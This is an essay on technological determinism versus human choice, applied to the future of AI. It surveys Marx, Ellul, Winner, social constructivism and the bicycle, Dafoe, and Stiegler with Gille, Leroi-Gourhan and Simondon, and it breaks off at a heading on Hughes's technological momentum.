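# Technological Determinism and Human Choice over the Future of AI

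## What technological determinism says and what it denies

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic, that it largely determines the shape of society, or both. Historians, economists and philosophers have argued about these views since the nineteenth century, for most of that time with mills, railways and factories in mind. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. If nobody can stop or redirect AI, it is unclear whether anyone is choosing its future, and there is little reason to debate which future to choose.

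Determinists deny, or at least minimize, agency, which is the capacity of a person, firm, state or larger group to choose between real alternatives and affect the outcome by choosing. An engineer who refuses to work on a weapon, and whose employer fills the post a week later, has made a choice but has not affected whether the weapon exists. Agency also depends on who is acting. One company may be unable to affect whether a technology arrives, because a rival would build it anyway, while all the companies acting together, or the governments that regulate them, could decide whether it does. "No single actor can stop this" therefore does not imply "nobody can stop this", though people easily infer the second from the first.

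To call an event inevitable is to say that it will happen whatever anyone chooses, which is a much stronger claim than saying that it will happen. A forecaster can be almost certain that a stable democracy will hold its next election on schedule, but the election will take place only because thousands of officials and millions of voters choose to take part. Confidence in a prediction about technology may likewise depend on confidence about what people will decide.

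### Two claims under one name

Philosophers use "determinism" on its own to mean the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including human decisions. This thesis is not specifically about machines. If it is true and a government cancels a weapons programme, the past fixed the cancellation, but the programme still ended because the government cancelled it. Technological determinists make the narrower claim that technical causes, rather than the preferences of parliaments, customers or engineers, produce outcomes. A person can accept either thesis and reject the other.

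Technological determinism contains two claims. The autonomy claim is that technology develops largely by its own logic, so that each step follows from the last and what people want has little effect. The shaping claim is that technology largely determines how people work, what they believe and who holds power. People often make both claims, but neither entails the other. A government might deliberately choose motorways over railways, and three generations might then live in the suburbs that motorways make possible. Technology would have strongly shaped their lives, but it would not have developed autonomously. Conversely, inventions might arrive in a fixed order while each society decides how to use them, in which case the autonomy claim would hold without the shaping claim.

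Popular talk about AI confuses the shaping claim with the autonomy claim. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* uses as an example a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025, titled "AI could wipe out the working class". The lecture's title expresses a drastic shaping claim. But it is also a warning, which is only worth giving if somebody can act on it, so it fits badly with the autonomy claim.

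### From Marx's hand-mill to Winner

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord", whereas the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of historians' essays, traces the modern debate to that remark. Taken literally, it is a very strong claim that technology shapes society. In the mechanism Winner (1977) reconstructs in *Autonomous Technology*, the tools, energy and labour available to a society (Marx's "forces of production") require a certain division of labour. Property and class grow out of that division, and each class develops its own outlook. On Winner's reading, people take an active part in this process by responding to what is possible and necessary in their time, rather than being passively pushed about by machines.

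The history fits the slogan poorly in any case. The sociologist MacKenzie's "Marx and the Machine" cites work by the historian Marc Bloch which suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. If Bloch was right, the lords did not want their peasants to own the device that supposedly brought them to power.

Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929), the American economist whom many credit with the term "technological determinism", thought that technology shapes habits of mind. In his view, people who tend machines all day come to see the world as impersonal cause and effect. The machine, he wrote, "throws out anthropomorphic habits of thought", meaning the habit of explaining events by somebody's intentions. The sociologist William Ogburn added the idea of cultural lag, in which institutions trail technical change by years. The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler later developed a far more radical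 version of the idea that technology outruns culture.

Another French thinker, Jacques Ellul, emphasized the autonomy of technology. *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964) is about what Ellul called technique: the totality of rational methods, in every field of human activity, that aim at absolute efficiency. It includes office procedures and advertising campaigns as well as turbines. If efficiency is the only test, people have little left to choose, because one method will prove most efficient and they will adopt it. Winner quotes Ellul's conclusion that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy" and takes it to mean that people lose whatever independence technique gains. But efficiency depends on the goal, and Ellul's argument works only if everyone agrees on what the goal is.

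In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked whether technology evolves in a fixed sequence and how a given technology imposes a social order, both questions that a historian might check. He thought that there was a sequence, and that a society must pass through the age of the hand-mill before it reaches the steam-mill, because accumulated knowledge and practical skill limit what anyone can build. Building a steam engine, for example, required casting large iron cylinders accurately as well as knowing that steam expands, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get a good fit between piston and cylinder. But Heilbroner applied the claim only to societies that wanted a technology of production in the first place, and he admitted that the evidence made the sequence plausible without proving it.

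Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism" about the social order. Unlike craftsmen working at home, a steam-driven factory needs workers who come to one site and keep the hours of the machinery, and managers to coordinate them. The technology shapes how work is organized to that extent, but it does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union ran much the same equipment as the capitalist countries and called itself socialist, and Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth with "industrial manager" in place of "industrial capitalist". Even the narrower effects are easy to overstate. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, although engineers liked to say that the typewriter brought women into offices.

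The essay ends with an idea that later literature has underused. Heilbroner held that determinism is a problem of a particular historical epoch, in which markets and science have set technical change loose while the agencies that might control it are "still rudimentary". On this view, how far technological determinism is true depends partly on politics, because it is more nearly true of a society with weak public control over technology than of one with strong control.

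Winner's book, published a decade later, is the fullest study of the fear that technology has escaped human direction. Winner labels every version of that fear "autonomous technology" and tries to find what is sound in it. In Winner's account, the strongest form of determinism rests on two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that technical change is the most important source of social change. Few thinkers have defended both without hedging, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, each layer a function of the ones below.

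Critics reply that nobody can separate technology from climate, religion, markets and other influences well enough to show that it matters most, and that a new device makes actions possible without forcing anyone to take them. Winner accepts that proof is difficult but thinks scholars have used the difficulty as an excuse to stop looking. Railways, electrification and mass communication plainly shaped modern life, and saying that many factors were involved explains little.

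Winner is more interested in how people acting freely can together produce an outcome that none of them directs. His book's best illustration is the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's 1954 testimony about the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer said the 1949 programme made little technical sense, so one could still argue against wanting the bomb at all. By 1951 the design had become "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Nothing compelled the physicists in any ordinary sense, and Winner says such outcomes are not inevitable in an absolute sense. "Autonomous technology" can therefore reasonably mean technology whose development no person or group effectively directs, though people carry out every step.

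Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending whom Winner cites, objected even to this. He wrote that people may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of being captive to weapons draws attention away from the officials who order them. His objection is strong where a small group makes the decisions, but weaker where they are spread over thousands of laboratories and firms.

### The bicycle and the constructivist reply

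In the 1980s a group of sociologists attacked the autonomy claim by studying how particular machines came to look as they do. Their position, social constructivism, is that social groups and their choices settle which technologies get developed and what form they take. In the founding text, *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker borrowed their method from the sociology of science. Researchers there had decided to explain true and false beliefs in the same way, so that belief in X-rays and belief in the non-existent "N-rays" would get the same kind of account. Applied to machines, this means that researchers can't explain a design's success by saying that it worked, and must instead explain why people came to regard it as working.

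Pinch and Bijker argued that the development of the bicycle looks like a straight line only in hindsight. In the usual story, the high-wheeled "Ordinary", later nicknamed the penny-farthing, gives way to Lawson's Bicyclette, a low machine with a chain drive, which leads to the modern bicycle. But around 1880 the Ordinary had several serious rivals, among them the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879, and manufacturers sold some of these commercially. The Bicyclette, the supposed ancestor, was a commercial failure. Pinch and Bijker therefore described development as variation followed by selection, with many branches, and held that the branches that survived were not the only ones that could have.

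The selecting was done by people who disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

 

Wealthy young men who raced the Ordinary saw it as fast and daring, while women, whose skirts caught in it and who risked a steep fall, saw it as a hazard. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later account of the method, describes two artefacts in one object, the "Unsafe machine" and the "Macho machine". Constructivists call this openness to different readings "interpretative flexibility" and the process that ends it "closure".

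The air tyre is an example of closure. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, according to *The Social Construction of Technology*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis. Few people liked it at first. Engineers found it impractical, others thought it ugly and prone to side-slipping, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration. The tyre then proved faster, and racers accepted it for its speed, which was not the problem Dunlop had set out to solve. By 1898, after a process that took nineteen years by the notes' account, the low-wheeled bicycle with a diamond frame, rear chain drive and air tyres had become the standard design.

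This is a good answer to Ellul. The same tyre ranked differently on vibration, speed, safety and looks, so efficiency alone could not determine which tyre was best until the groups concerned had decided what they wanted. It is a less complete answer to determinism in general. Cyclists decided that speed mattered, but air-filled tyres were faster because of the physical properties of rubber and roads, and other cyclists who wanted speed would have found the same thing.

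Constructivism has also drawn criticism from within. Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, restate its core claim that artefacts leave room for several designs and that whatever design results "could have been different". They object that an approach centred on the agency of groups neglects social structure. Some groups have money, patents and legal standing, while others are excluded from design decisions altogether. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* similarly argues that Pinch and Bijker separated the design's history from the wider society around it and said too little about how their "relevant social groups" form. The mountain bike is itself a difficult case for the view that closure is final, because it reopened an argument over the form of the bicycle that had seemed settled.

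### Three meanings and a question of scale

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, a contributor to Smith's volume, noticed that people in this debate often meant different things by technological determinism, and he separated three senses of the term. In the norm-based sense, a society has come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and these norms have displaced ethical and political ones. Ellul is the obvious example. In the law-like sense, the state of technology and the laws of nature permit only one course of development, whatever people believe or want. In the sense of unintended consequences, people choose their technologies but cannot foresee or control what follows, which is much of what worried Winner.

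Bimber argued that only the law-like sense should be called technological determinism. People hold norms and might give them up, and a failure of foresight reflects human ignorance. The distinction matters because the senses call for different responses. A society guided by a norm can argue about the norm. One that keeps getting surprised can test more, move more slowly, or keep its decisions reversible, while one subject to a law of development can only prepare.

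In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended technological determinism, complaining that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims without engaging them. His typology treats determinism as a family of claims that put more than the usual emphasis on technology's autonomous tendencies and on its power to shape society. A claim can therefore be more or less determinist, and a person can strongly emphasise one of these two aspects but not the other. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, also defend the concept against the charge of simplicity and set out four typologies of it.

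Dafoe attributes some of the disagreement to the word "technology". Winner distinguishes apparatus (tools and machines), technique (skills and procedures), organisation (factories, bureaucracies, armies) and networks that join people and apparatus over long distances. If "technology" covers all of these, "technology shapes society" is close to a truism, because a factory or an army is already part of society. If the word covers only apparatus, the claim is bold and often false.

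Dafoe suggests that determinists and constructivists can both be right, at different scales. The bicycle's design seems wide open in a close study of the 1880s, when makers tried one wheel arrangement after another and fashion, dress codes and racing all affected which ones sold. Over two or three centuries, transport became faster and engines more powerful, and it is hard to name a person whose different choice would have reversed that broad trend. Dafoe's explanation is that economic and military competition weeds out the societies and technologies that fall behind.

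This brings the two camps closer than their polemics suggest. Pinch and Bijker also describe a process of variation and selection, but they think social groups do the selecting, based on their own ideas of what a machine is for, while Dafoe attributes selection over the long run to rivalry. He therefore treats constructivist theories as special cases of a general theory of selection.

The argument from scale needs some care, though. History may look more determined over long periods partly because of how it is written. A historian who covers three centuries in one chapter has no space for the meetings at which things might have gone differently, but leaving them out doesn't show that they didn't matter. Broad descriptions are also more likely to be true than detailed ones. "Transport will get faster" fits almost any history, and it doesn't help somebody choose between a tramway and a motorway.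 And a trend that looks fixed over centuries leaves plenty of room for choice within a decade, which is the span over which governments and companies make decisions about AI.

### Existence, date, form and use

"Inevitable" needs splitting up too. When people call a technology inevitable, they may mean any of four things:

- its existence: somebody, somewhere, will eventually build something of this general kind;
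- its date: it will arrive at about a certain time, and no decision will move that time by much;
- its form: it will have this design and not some other that would also have worked;
- its use: people will put it to these purposes, on this scale and under these owners.

Evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. The usual mistake is to argue for existence and then draw conclusions about use.

For the bicycle, inevitability is easiest to defend as the claim that the machine would exist at all. Around 1880, so many makers were trying out rival machines that a pedal-driven two-wheeler would very likely have existed without any one of them. Even this claim depends on metalworking, passable roads and customers with money to spend, and nobody can test it against a history that went differently.

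The dates of inventions are less tightly determined. Knowledge and skill set an earliest date, as Heilbroner's example of the steam-engine cylinder shows, but no latest one. Hero of Alexandria built a working steam device in antiquity, and it remained a toy for well over a thousand years. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but were not widely adopted in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and no guild traditions hindered them. The Bicyclette also failed on the market, years before bicycles with its general layout became standard.

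The constructivists' case is strongest on the bicycle's form, since racers, women riders, manufacturers and opponents of cycling all put different pressures on the design. Physics ruled out some designs but left more than one possible. The bicycle's use was even more open. The same kind of machine could serve for racing or for getting to work, and whether women could respectably ride one depended on moral opinion and dress codes, which UMSL's notes list among the pressures on the design. A society can also change its mind about who rides, where and under what rules long after the design has settled.

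Claims about AI need to be sorted in the same way. The claim that somebody will eventually build machines able to do most intellectual work is about existence, and the claim that this will happen by 2030 is about the date. Whether such machines are general-purpose agents or narrower tools is a question of form, and whether employers replace their staff with them is a question of use. In December 2026, the most capable publicly available general models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese and are some months behind. These systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

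## Stiegler's claim that technology runs ahead of humanity

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) thought that philosophers had neglected technology since Plato, and he spent his career trying to remedy this. He called his subject "technics", which covers tools, skills and whole technical systems. The idea that technology runs ahead of humanity paraphrases a claim in his first book, *Technics and Time, 1*, published in French in 1994: "Technics evolves more quickly than culture" (Stiegler, 1998). He corrected himself in the next sentence, saying that the two are, more accurately, in a tension that involves "both advance and delay".

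Stiegler did not believe that humanity and technology had ever been separate, so he did not think people could solve the problem of culture lagging behind technology simply by speeding culture up or holding technology back.

Stiegler wanted to know whether people can predict how technics will develop and, if possible, steer it. He asked what power we have over power, a question that is clearer in French, which has two words for "power". *Puissance* is the capacity that technology provides, such as the capacity to destroy a city, while *pouvoir* is the ability to decide what happens to that capacity. A country can gain a lot of *puissance* without gaining any *pouvoir*. Stiegler thought that Europeans had trusted since Descartes that they would have both, but lost that trust around the First World War.

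Stiegler's claim conflicts with Aristotle's view that a product of craft, unlike a plant, has no source of movement in itself. If Aristotle was right, technology develops only as its makers direct. Stiegler thought that three twentieth-century French writers had shown otherwise: the historian Bertrand Gille, the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan and the philosopher Gilbert Simondon.

### Gille's loose determinism

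Gille's main concept was the technical system, the interdependent technologies of a period, which settle around a common level of development. For example, steam engines helped steelmakers make better steel, which engineers used to build better engines. Because the parts depend on each other, one weak part can hold back the rest. In the early 1850s, trains were becoming so heavy and fast that the cost of replacing worn iron rails threatened to ruin the railways. Henry Bessemer's new furnace then made steel rails affordable. Gille thought that such limits drive technical change because they show inventors where to work.

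Inventors therefore have little freedom in Gille's account. They have to combine existing techniques, and they succeed only when science, industry and the market are ready. Gille called this "loose determinism", a phrase he took from J. L. Maunoury. Nobody can predict which path technology will take, but it looks necessary afterwards.

Almost any path looks necessary afterwards, as Pinch and Bijker showed with the bicycle. A historian who knows that steel rails arrived will see the iron railway as a step that had to lead to them. But the companies might have run lighter trains or built fewer lines, and Gille offers no test for telling a necessary path from one that merely happened. Gille also describes a case in which politics changed the timing. French governments put duties on English iron, which by his account held back the French iron industry and the techniques that relied on it. The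 duties did not stop the technology from existing, because the English already had it.

Gille also thought the relation between invention and demand had reversed. Inventions once had to wait until the economy and society could absorb them. In the twentieth century, firms and governments began to pay for research to get inventions. Gille's example is the industrial laboratory that Gilles Holst ran at Philips. France's Fifth Economic Plan even said that the future "must be organized". Gille complained that the planners had organized only the technology and its economic effects, leaving social and cultural life to adjust as best it could, and he wanted them to plan for that adjustment too.

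Stiegler's argument from speed begins with his doubt that this could work. Gille assumed that the new technical system would eventually settle down, as earlier ones had, and give schools, laws and families something stable to adjust to. If the system normally operates through constant innovation, it will never settle, and any adjustment will be out of date by the time it is made.

### Leroi-Gourhan's ploughs

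In two books, published in 1943 and 1945, Leroi-Gourhan distinguished technical tendencies, which he called "inevitable, predictable, rectilinear", from technical facts, which he called "unpredictable and whimsical". Peoples in Alaska, Brazil and Africa all wore ornaments of wood or bone in the lower lip, although no one had shown that they shared an origin. Malaysian, Japanese and Tibetan ploughs do have a common history, but each people built and yoked its plough differently, used it on different soil and gave it a different meaning. Leroi-Gourhan concluded that the tendency towards the plough is universal, but that the ploughs farmers own are always local versions of it.

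The tendency comes partly from physics and partly from what people want. Builders in many places arrive at sloping roofs and put handles on axes because few other arrangements work, but a roof also requires someone who wants shelter. Leroi-Gourhan compared the tendency to a ray of light that bends differently in each material it passes through, with the traditions of different peoples as the materials. Johnson (2022), in *The Prehistory of Technology*, calls this a technological determinism and likens it to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species in similar surroundings come to look alike.

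This is a good argument that certain general kinds of tool will exist. It gives much less reason to expect a particular design or use, and almost none to expect a tool by a particular date. Leroi-Gourhan also applied it too broadly. In the same passage where he says that a flint held in the hand will acquire a handle, he says that a matriarchal society will become patriarchal "sooner or later". The properties of stone and wood do not require that change, and anthropologists have largely abandoned the theory behind it. He admitted that a tendency becomes visible only through the facts that express it, so nobody can list tendencies beforehand, and it is easy to find one wherever several cases look alike.

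Stiegler was more interested in what happens to the local versions. Cultures can adapt a universal tendency in different ways only if they have some separation from each other and from the technology. Worldwide industry and telecommunications reduce that separation, and Stiegler wondered whether ethnic groups could still shape technology as they once had. He still expected diversity, but from a different source, which he said little about.

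### Simondon's engine

In 1958, Simondon described a process called concretization, in which the parts of a machine gradually take on several functions and come to depend on each other. An early engine, for example, has a separate cooling system, and if that system fails while the engine keeps running, the engine may be ruined. In a more concrete engine, running the engine also cools it.

His best example is the Guimbal turbine, a small hydroelectric unit whose generator sits in an oil-filled case inside the water pipe. The water turns the turbine and carries away the generator's heat. The oil lubricates the generator, insulates its coil, carries heat to the case and keeps the water out. Engineers could not have reached this design by adding one part at a time, because each part of the solution works only once the whole exists. The generator has to be small to fit in the pipe, and such a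 small generator would overheat anywhere else.

Stiegler drew one of his most determinist conclusions from cases like this. He wrote that in the industrial age the human being is "no longer the intentional actor" in technical evolution and has become its operator. On this view, engineers find out what the machine requires and supply it.

But the turbine is also evidence against this, because no intermediate version would have worked, so someone had to imagine the finished arrangement first. Simondon recognized this and said such inventions need a power of anticipation that exists neither in nature nor in existing machines. Stiegler agreed, but added that people get this power from earlier technical objects. That is plausible, since an engineer who had never seen a turbine would be unlikely to think of putting one in a pipe with its generator. But the engineer still has to imagine the new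 arrangement. And how well the water, oil and generator work together doesn't determine whether anybody should dam the river.

### From discovery to use

Gille offered some numbers for the speed of technical change, and Stiegler repeats them. They give the time between a scientific discovery and the technology based on it:

| Technology | Years from discovery to use |
|---|---|
| Photography | 102 |
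| Telephone | 56 |
| Radio | 35 |
| Television | 12 |
| Radar | 14 |
| Uranium bomb | 6 |
| Transistor | 5 |

The list is weak evidence for the dramatic trend it appears to show, because it has only seven entries, all of them famous successes, and Gille could easily have chosen others. Including either the solar cell or the laser would have broken the trend. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, 115 years after Edmond Becquerel discovered the photovoltaic effect in 1839. The first laser came 43 years after Einstein described stimulated emission in 1917.

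The dates could also be chosen differently. Gille measures photography from 1727 to 1829, but Nicéphore Niépce had made a photograph by about 1827, and the public did not hear of Louis Daguerre's process until 1839.

A more serious problem is that any such list favours short intervals for recent discoveries. Gille published his figures in 1978, so a discovery from 1940 could appear only if somebody had found a use for it within 38 years, while one from 1727 could appear even if that had taken two and a half centuries. The intervals would therefore tend to shrink towards the end of the list even if discoveries were not being put to use any faster.

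Research may well have sped up anyway, since governments and companies were spending far more on it in 1945 than in 1829. But the figures measure only the gap between science and technology, not how fast laws, schools or customs change, so they cannot show that technology moves faster than culture.

William Ogburn's idea of cultural lag, set out in 1922, concerns the gap between technology and culture. His standard example was industrial accidents. By about 1870 American factories were injuring many workers, but most states had no compensation laws until the 1910s, so for several decades workers and their families bore the cost.

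Ogburn's lag can end. Once a state passes a compensation law, its institutions have caught up, at least on that point. Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician and biologist, made a similar complaint in 1945. He described tools as organs outside the body, and Ross (2023), in *Too Soon / Too Late*, quotes his remark that "the development of the adjustors has lagged so far behind". The adjustors are the human capacities that fit actions to good ends. Stiegler later adopted much of Lotka's vocabulary but was less hopeful about catching up. In his view, the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last one, and they judge new technology using habits and ideas that come from older technology such as writing and print.

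Both versions share a weakness, because saying that an institution lags requires knowing what it ought to have become. Many factory owners in 1880 would have said that existing negligence law suited industry very well. Compensation laws were delayed partly because of who held power, and calling the delay a lag obscures that conflict of interests.

### Epimetheus and the first tools

The subtitle of Stiegler's book, *The Fault of Epimetheus*, refers to a story in Plato's *Protagoras*. The gods ask two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, to equip the new mortal creatures, and Epimetheus persuades his brother to let him do it alone. He gives the animals strength, speed, wings or burrows so that no species will die out. Then he finds that he has forgotten the humans, who are still naked and unarmed, and has nothing left to give them. Prometheus steals fire and skill in the crafts for them, but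 not political wisdom, which Zeus keeps and people receive only later.

Stiegler took the story to mean that there is no human nature underneath the tools. Other animals have qualities of their own, while humans begin with a lack and make up for it with tools. He called this a "default of origin", from the French *défaut*, which means both a lack and a flaw. The brothers' names also fit his argument, since Prometheus stands for foresight and Epimetheus for understanding that comes after the mistake. This is the same pairing of advance and delay as in the introduction.

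Stiegler looked for evidence in Leroi-Gourhan's later work on human origins. In 1959 archaeologists in East Africa found stone tools and the skull of a creature they named *Zinjanthropus*, which had walked upright and had a small brain. Leroi-Gourhan inferred that human evolution began with upright walking, which freed the hands for tools and the face for speech, and that the large brain developed afterwards. Many researchers have since credited the tools to *Homo habilis*, another species from the same site, but its brain was also small by modern standards, so the correction doesn't change the order of events.

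If that order is right, toolmaking and the brain developed together over a very long time, each affecting the other, rather than a fully formed human mind inventing the tool. Stiegler calls this joint development "epiphylogenesis", which Gorny and Radman, in *From Epiphylogenesis to General Organology*, explain in its simplest sense as a technically conditioned co-evolution. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, because its genes do not record what it learned. But a chipped flint preserves something of how its maker worked, so a child can learn from it after the maker is dead, and in this way humans inherit a past they never lived through.

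Johnson finds this reading of prehistory too uniform. Stiegler insists that toolmaking, language, society and foresight all arrived at once, and he shows little interest in the stages over the some two million years between the earliest toolmakers and modern people. Leroi-Gourhan, by contrast, was willing to say that an early toolmaker was already human in some ways and not yet in others. Johnson's objection also raises a problem for the claim about speed. If humans and tools have always stood in the same relation of advance and delay, it is hard to see what is special about the present. To argue that something new is happening, Stiegler needs the differences of pace that he ignores in prehistory.

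Stiegler could point to one such difference, since he notes that the structure of the human cortex eventually stabilized while technology kept changing. Technology has therefore literally outpaced human biology for tens of thousands of years. People have kept up through culture, by teaching each other things.

New technology often overtakes a particular generation, whose skills, laws and expectations grew up around older technology. This is a conflict between two ways of life that both depend on technology. There is no purely human way of life to go back to, so it is misleading to picture a complete humanity that technology later overtook.

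### Poison, cure and artificial stupidity

In his later work Stiegler described every technology as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both a poison and a cure. He took the term from his teacher Jacques Derrida, who had written about Plato's discussion of writing. Writing helps people to remember, but people who rely on it may stop exercising their memories. Because relying on writing changes the user, Stiegler's view differs from the familiar one that a tool is neutral and everything depends on who uses it.

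Stiegler calls the way societies deal with a new *pharmakon* the "doubly epokhal redoubling". *Epokhē* is Greek for suspension. A new technology first suspends existing habits and institutions, which stop working as they did. People may then develop the knowledge and institutions that make the technology part of a way of life they can value. For example, Stiegler points out that Greek citizenship would have been impossible without teachers of letters. People had to found schools for the alphabet to produce citizens who could read the law.

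Nothing guarantees that the new knowledge will come. Stiegler distinguishes adapting to a technology from adopting it. People who adapt comply with a system that others have designed, while people who adopt a technology make it their own and change it in the process. A taxi driver who follows an app's route at the app's price is adapting. If the drivers pooled their records and rewrote the rules for assigning trips, they would be adopting the same technology. Crogan (2022), in *Dis-automation*, connects this distinction with the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who thought that a child learns to live in the world by creatively taking up objects such as a teddy bear. Winnicott warned that a life of compliance brings a feeling that nothing matters.

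Stiegler thought automation makes adoption harder because it can act before anyone has had time to think. In the 1990s he was already worried about nanosecond stock trading and missile guidance, where people hand decisions to machines because they are too slow to decide themselves. Crogan describes how Stiegler later extended this worry to everyday life, where digital platforms predict what users will do next and steer them towards it, processing their data faster than they can reflect.

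Stiegler applied this argument to artificial intelligence in a lecture in Shanghai on 23 November 2018. He postulated that all reflective intelligence is artificial, because people think with writing, diagrams, instruments and libraries (Stiegler, 2018). On this view, AI continues something very old and is not an alien rival. He also did not find it strange that machines outperform people, since nobody would make a bow or a car that was no faster than a human being.

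Stiegler worried about "artificial stupidity", by which he meant automation that destroys the knowledge people need to live well. Billions of people leave traces on digital networks, and companies use these traces to guide what other people do, much as ants guide each other with scent. Stiegler called the traces "digital pheromones" and recalled that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had feared in 1948 that his science might lead to a fascist state of ants. He also gave the example of software from the Paris research institute IRCAM that sang a Mozart aria with every note exactly right but was unbearable to hear.

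Stiegler placed his hope in what he called bifurcation, a turn onto a path that does not follow from the calculated trend of the past. He said that bifurcation "exceeds all calculation" and that only knowledge can bring it about. He wanted to keep automation but make it serve "disautomatization", with machines taking over routine analysis so that people are free to depart from the routine. He considered this entirely possible if engineers changed how data are organized and the economy stopped rewarding the destruction of knowledge. He mentioned a programme under development in Plaine Commune, a district north of Paris, that was meant to work towards this.

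Stiegler's claim that machines cannot bifurcate is doubtful. Ross sets out three philosophical positions on ChatGPT from 2023. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo held that such programs neither learn nor invent, and that their answers vary only because programmers have included a random element. Catherine Malabou, who used to reserve this kind of flexibility for brains, now saw a creative dimension in machine learning, for instance in new moves in go. Yuk Hui thought that the programs had crossed a threshold because they use feedback to improve how they decide. Given what AI systems have since done in mathematics, it is no longer reasonable to say that they cannot produce anything new, so Stiegler was wrong if a bifurcation is simply a novelty.

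Stiegler may have been right about something narrower. A system that recommends videos to maximize viewing time can find very inventive ways to do so without evaluating whether viewing time is worth maximizing. Somebody chose that goal, and replacing it takes a different kind of decision. A machine might still be able to suggest a better goal. But a society that lets the system settle the goals as well as the means has given up a choice, however creative the system is.

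### Was Stiegler a determinist?

Critics including Richard Beardsworth and Mark Hansen have understandably accused Stiegler of technological determinism. In his discussion of Simondon, Stiegler writes that the technical dynamic precedes the social one and imposes itself on it. He says that wants form around industrial products, and that the rest of society must regulate itself by the laws of the technical object. He even suggests that the French Revolution was perhaps less a struggle for rights than an adaptation of society to a new technical system, although he admits that this takes the hypothesis to its extreme limit.

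Some of these sentences are Stiegler's account of what Simondon thought, but he says that Simondon's analysis should radicalize those of Gille and Leroi-Gourhan, so he can't disown the sentences entirely. A better defence is that the usual kind of determinism requires technology to act on a society separate from it, and Stiegler denies that the two are separate. He says that in the relation between human beings and the matter they organize, neither "hold[s] the secret of the other", and that even industrial technology needs people to anticipate what does not yet exist. He also leaves room for negotiation over how people use technical objects. In the 2018 lecture he gives politics the task of resisting the tendency of societies and their technologies to destroy themselves, which would make no sense if the outcome were already settled.

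This defence succeeds against the crude charge. Stiegler held a very strong version of the shaping claim, since he thought technology had helped make human beings what they are. His version of the autonomy claim was much weaker. He thought technical systems have tendencies that people can work with or against.

The defence lacks an account of who can do so. Humanity as a whole cannot take decisions the way a person, a firm or a government can. Knowing that humans and tools formed each other over two million years does not help a parliament work out whether it can change the course of an industry within five years. Stiegler's philosophy leaves room for agency but rarely specifies who has it. Gille, who thought about tariffs, investment and planning ministries, is more useful on that subject.

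### Whether speed removes choice

According to the argument from speed, a society needs time to notice a new technology, argue about it and act. If the technology changes again within that time, the decision fits a situation that no longer exists. Under constant innovation this happens repeatedly, so nobody is really deciding.

Stiegler mixes up the speed at which a machine operates with the speed at which one technology replaces another, and the two have different consequences. Computers on a stock exchange match orders far faster than anyone can follow, but the exchange may keep the same system for years, which gives its managers plenty of time to discuss how it should behave. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. Officials worked out these rules slowly and in advance, even though the rules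 take effect at once.

When a system operates too fast for people to judge each case, they can still set its rules in advance. How bad this is depends on whether they can undo the mistakes. It may not matter much on a stock exchange, where the authorities can often compensate for a bad rule afterwards, but it matters enormously with missiles.

Rapid replacement is the more serious difficulty, because legislators may end up writing rules for products that have already been replaced. Laws that regulate conduct outlast laws about particular devices. A law against fraud, for example, covers fraud by telegraph, telephone and chatbot. Governments and companies can also change the pace of technology, since their spending drives much of it. The argument treats that pace as a fact to which everyone must respond, and so assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

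Stiegler's own examples do not fit the idea that speed takes choice away, which implies that people should direct fast technologies the least and slow ones the most. The atomic bomb took six years by Gille's count, yet it was among the most deliberately directed projects in history, with a government choosing the goal, the sites and the budget. Stone tools changed so slowly that Stiegler finds it hard to imagine early humans as their inventors. He also compares technics to language, which changes over generations and which no speaker controls. Something other than speed must explain why the people involved could direct the bomb project but not stone tools or language. One obvious candidate is organization, since the bomb had a single sponsor who could give orders and withdraw funding, while language has millions of speakers who never make decisions as a group.

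Speed does make disorganization more harmful. A scattered group of people who might eventually agree on something in fifty years probably won't in two. Rapid change is therefore most dangerous where no institution has the authority to respond to it, and least dangerous where one already does and has rehearsed its response.

Even where such an institution exists, acting late may be expensive. A stock exchange could in principle go back to human brokers next year, even though its computers work in nanoseconds. The switch would be difficult because its customers, staff and suppliers have all arranged their business around the computers.

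## Why technologies become harder to steer as they grow

The American historian Thomas Hughes said that a large technical system gains "technological momentum", a growing resistance to change, as money, skills and institutions gather around it. This momentum keeps a stock exchange on its computers, for example. Hughes set out the idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a summary of the book, states, "The technology does not drive itself." People commit themselves to the system one by one, each for sensible reasons, until hardly anyone can bear the losses from changing it.

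### Electric power

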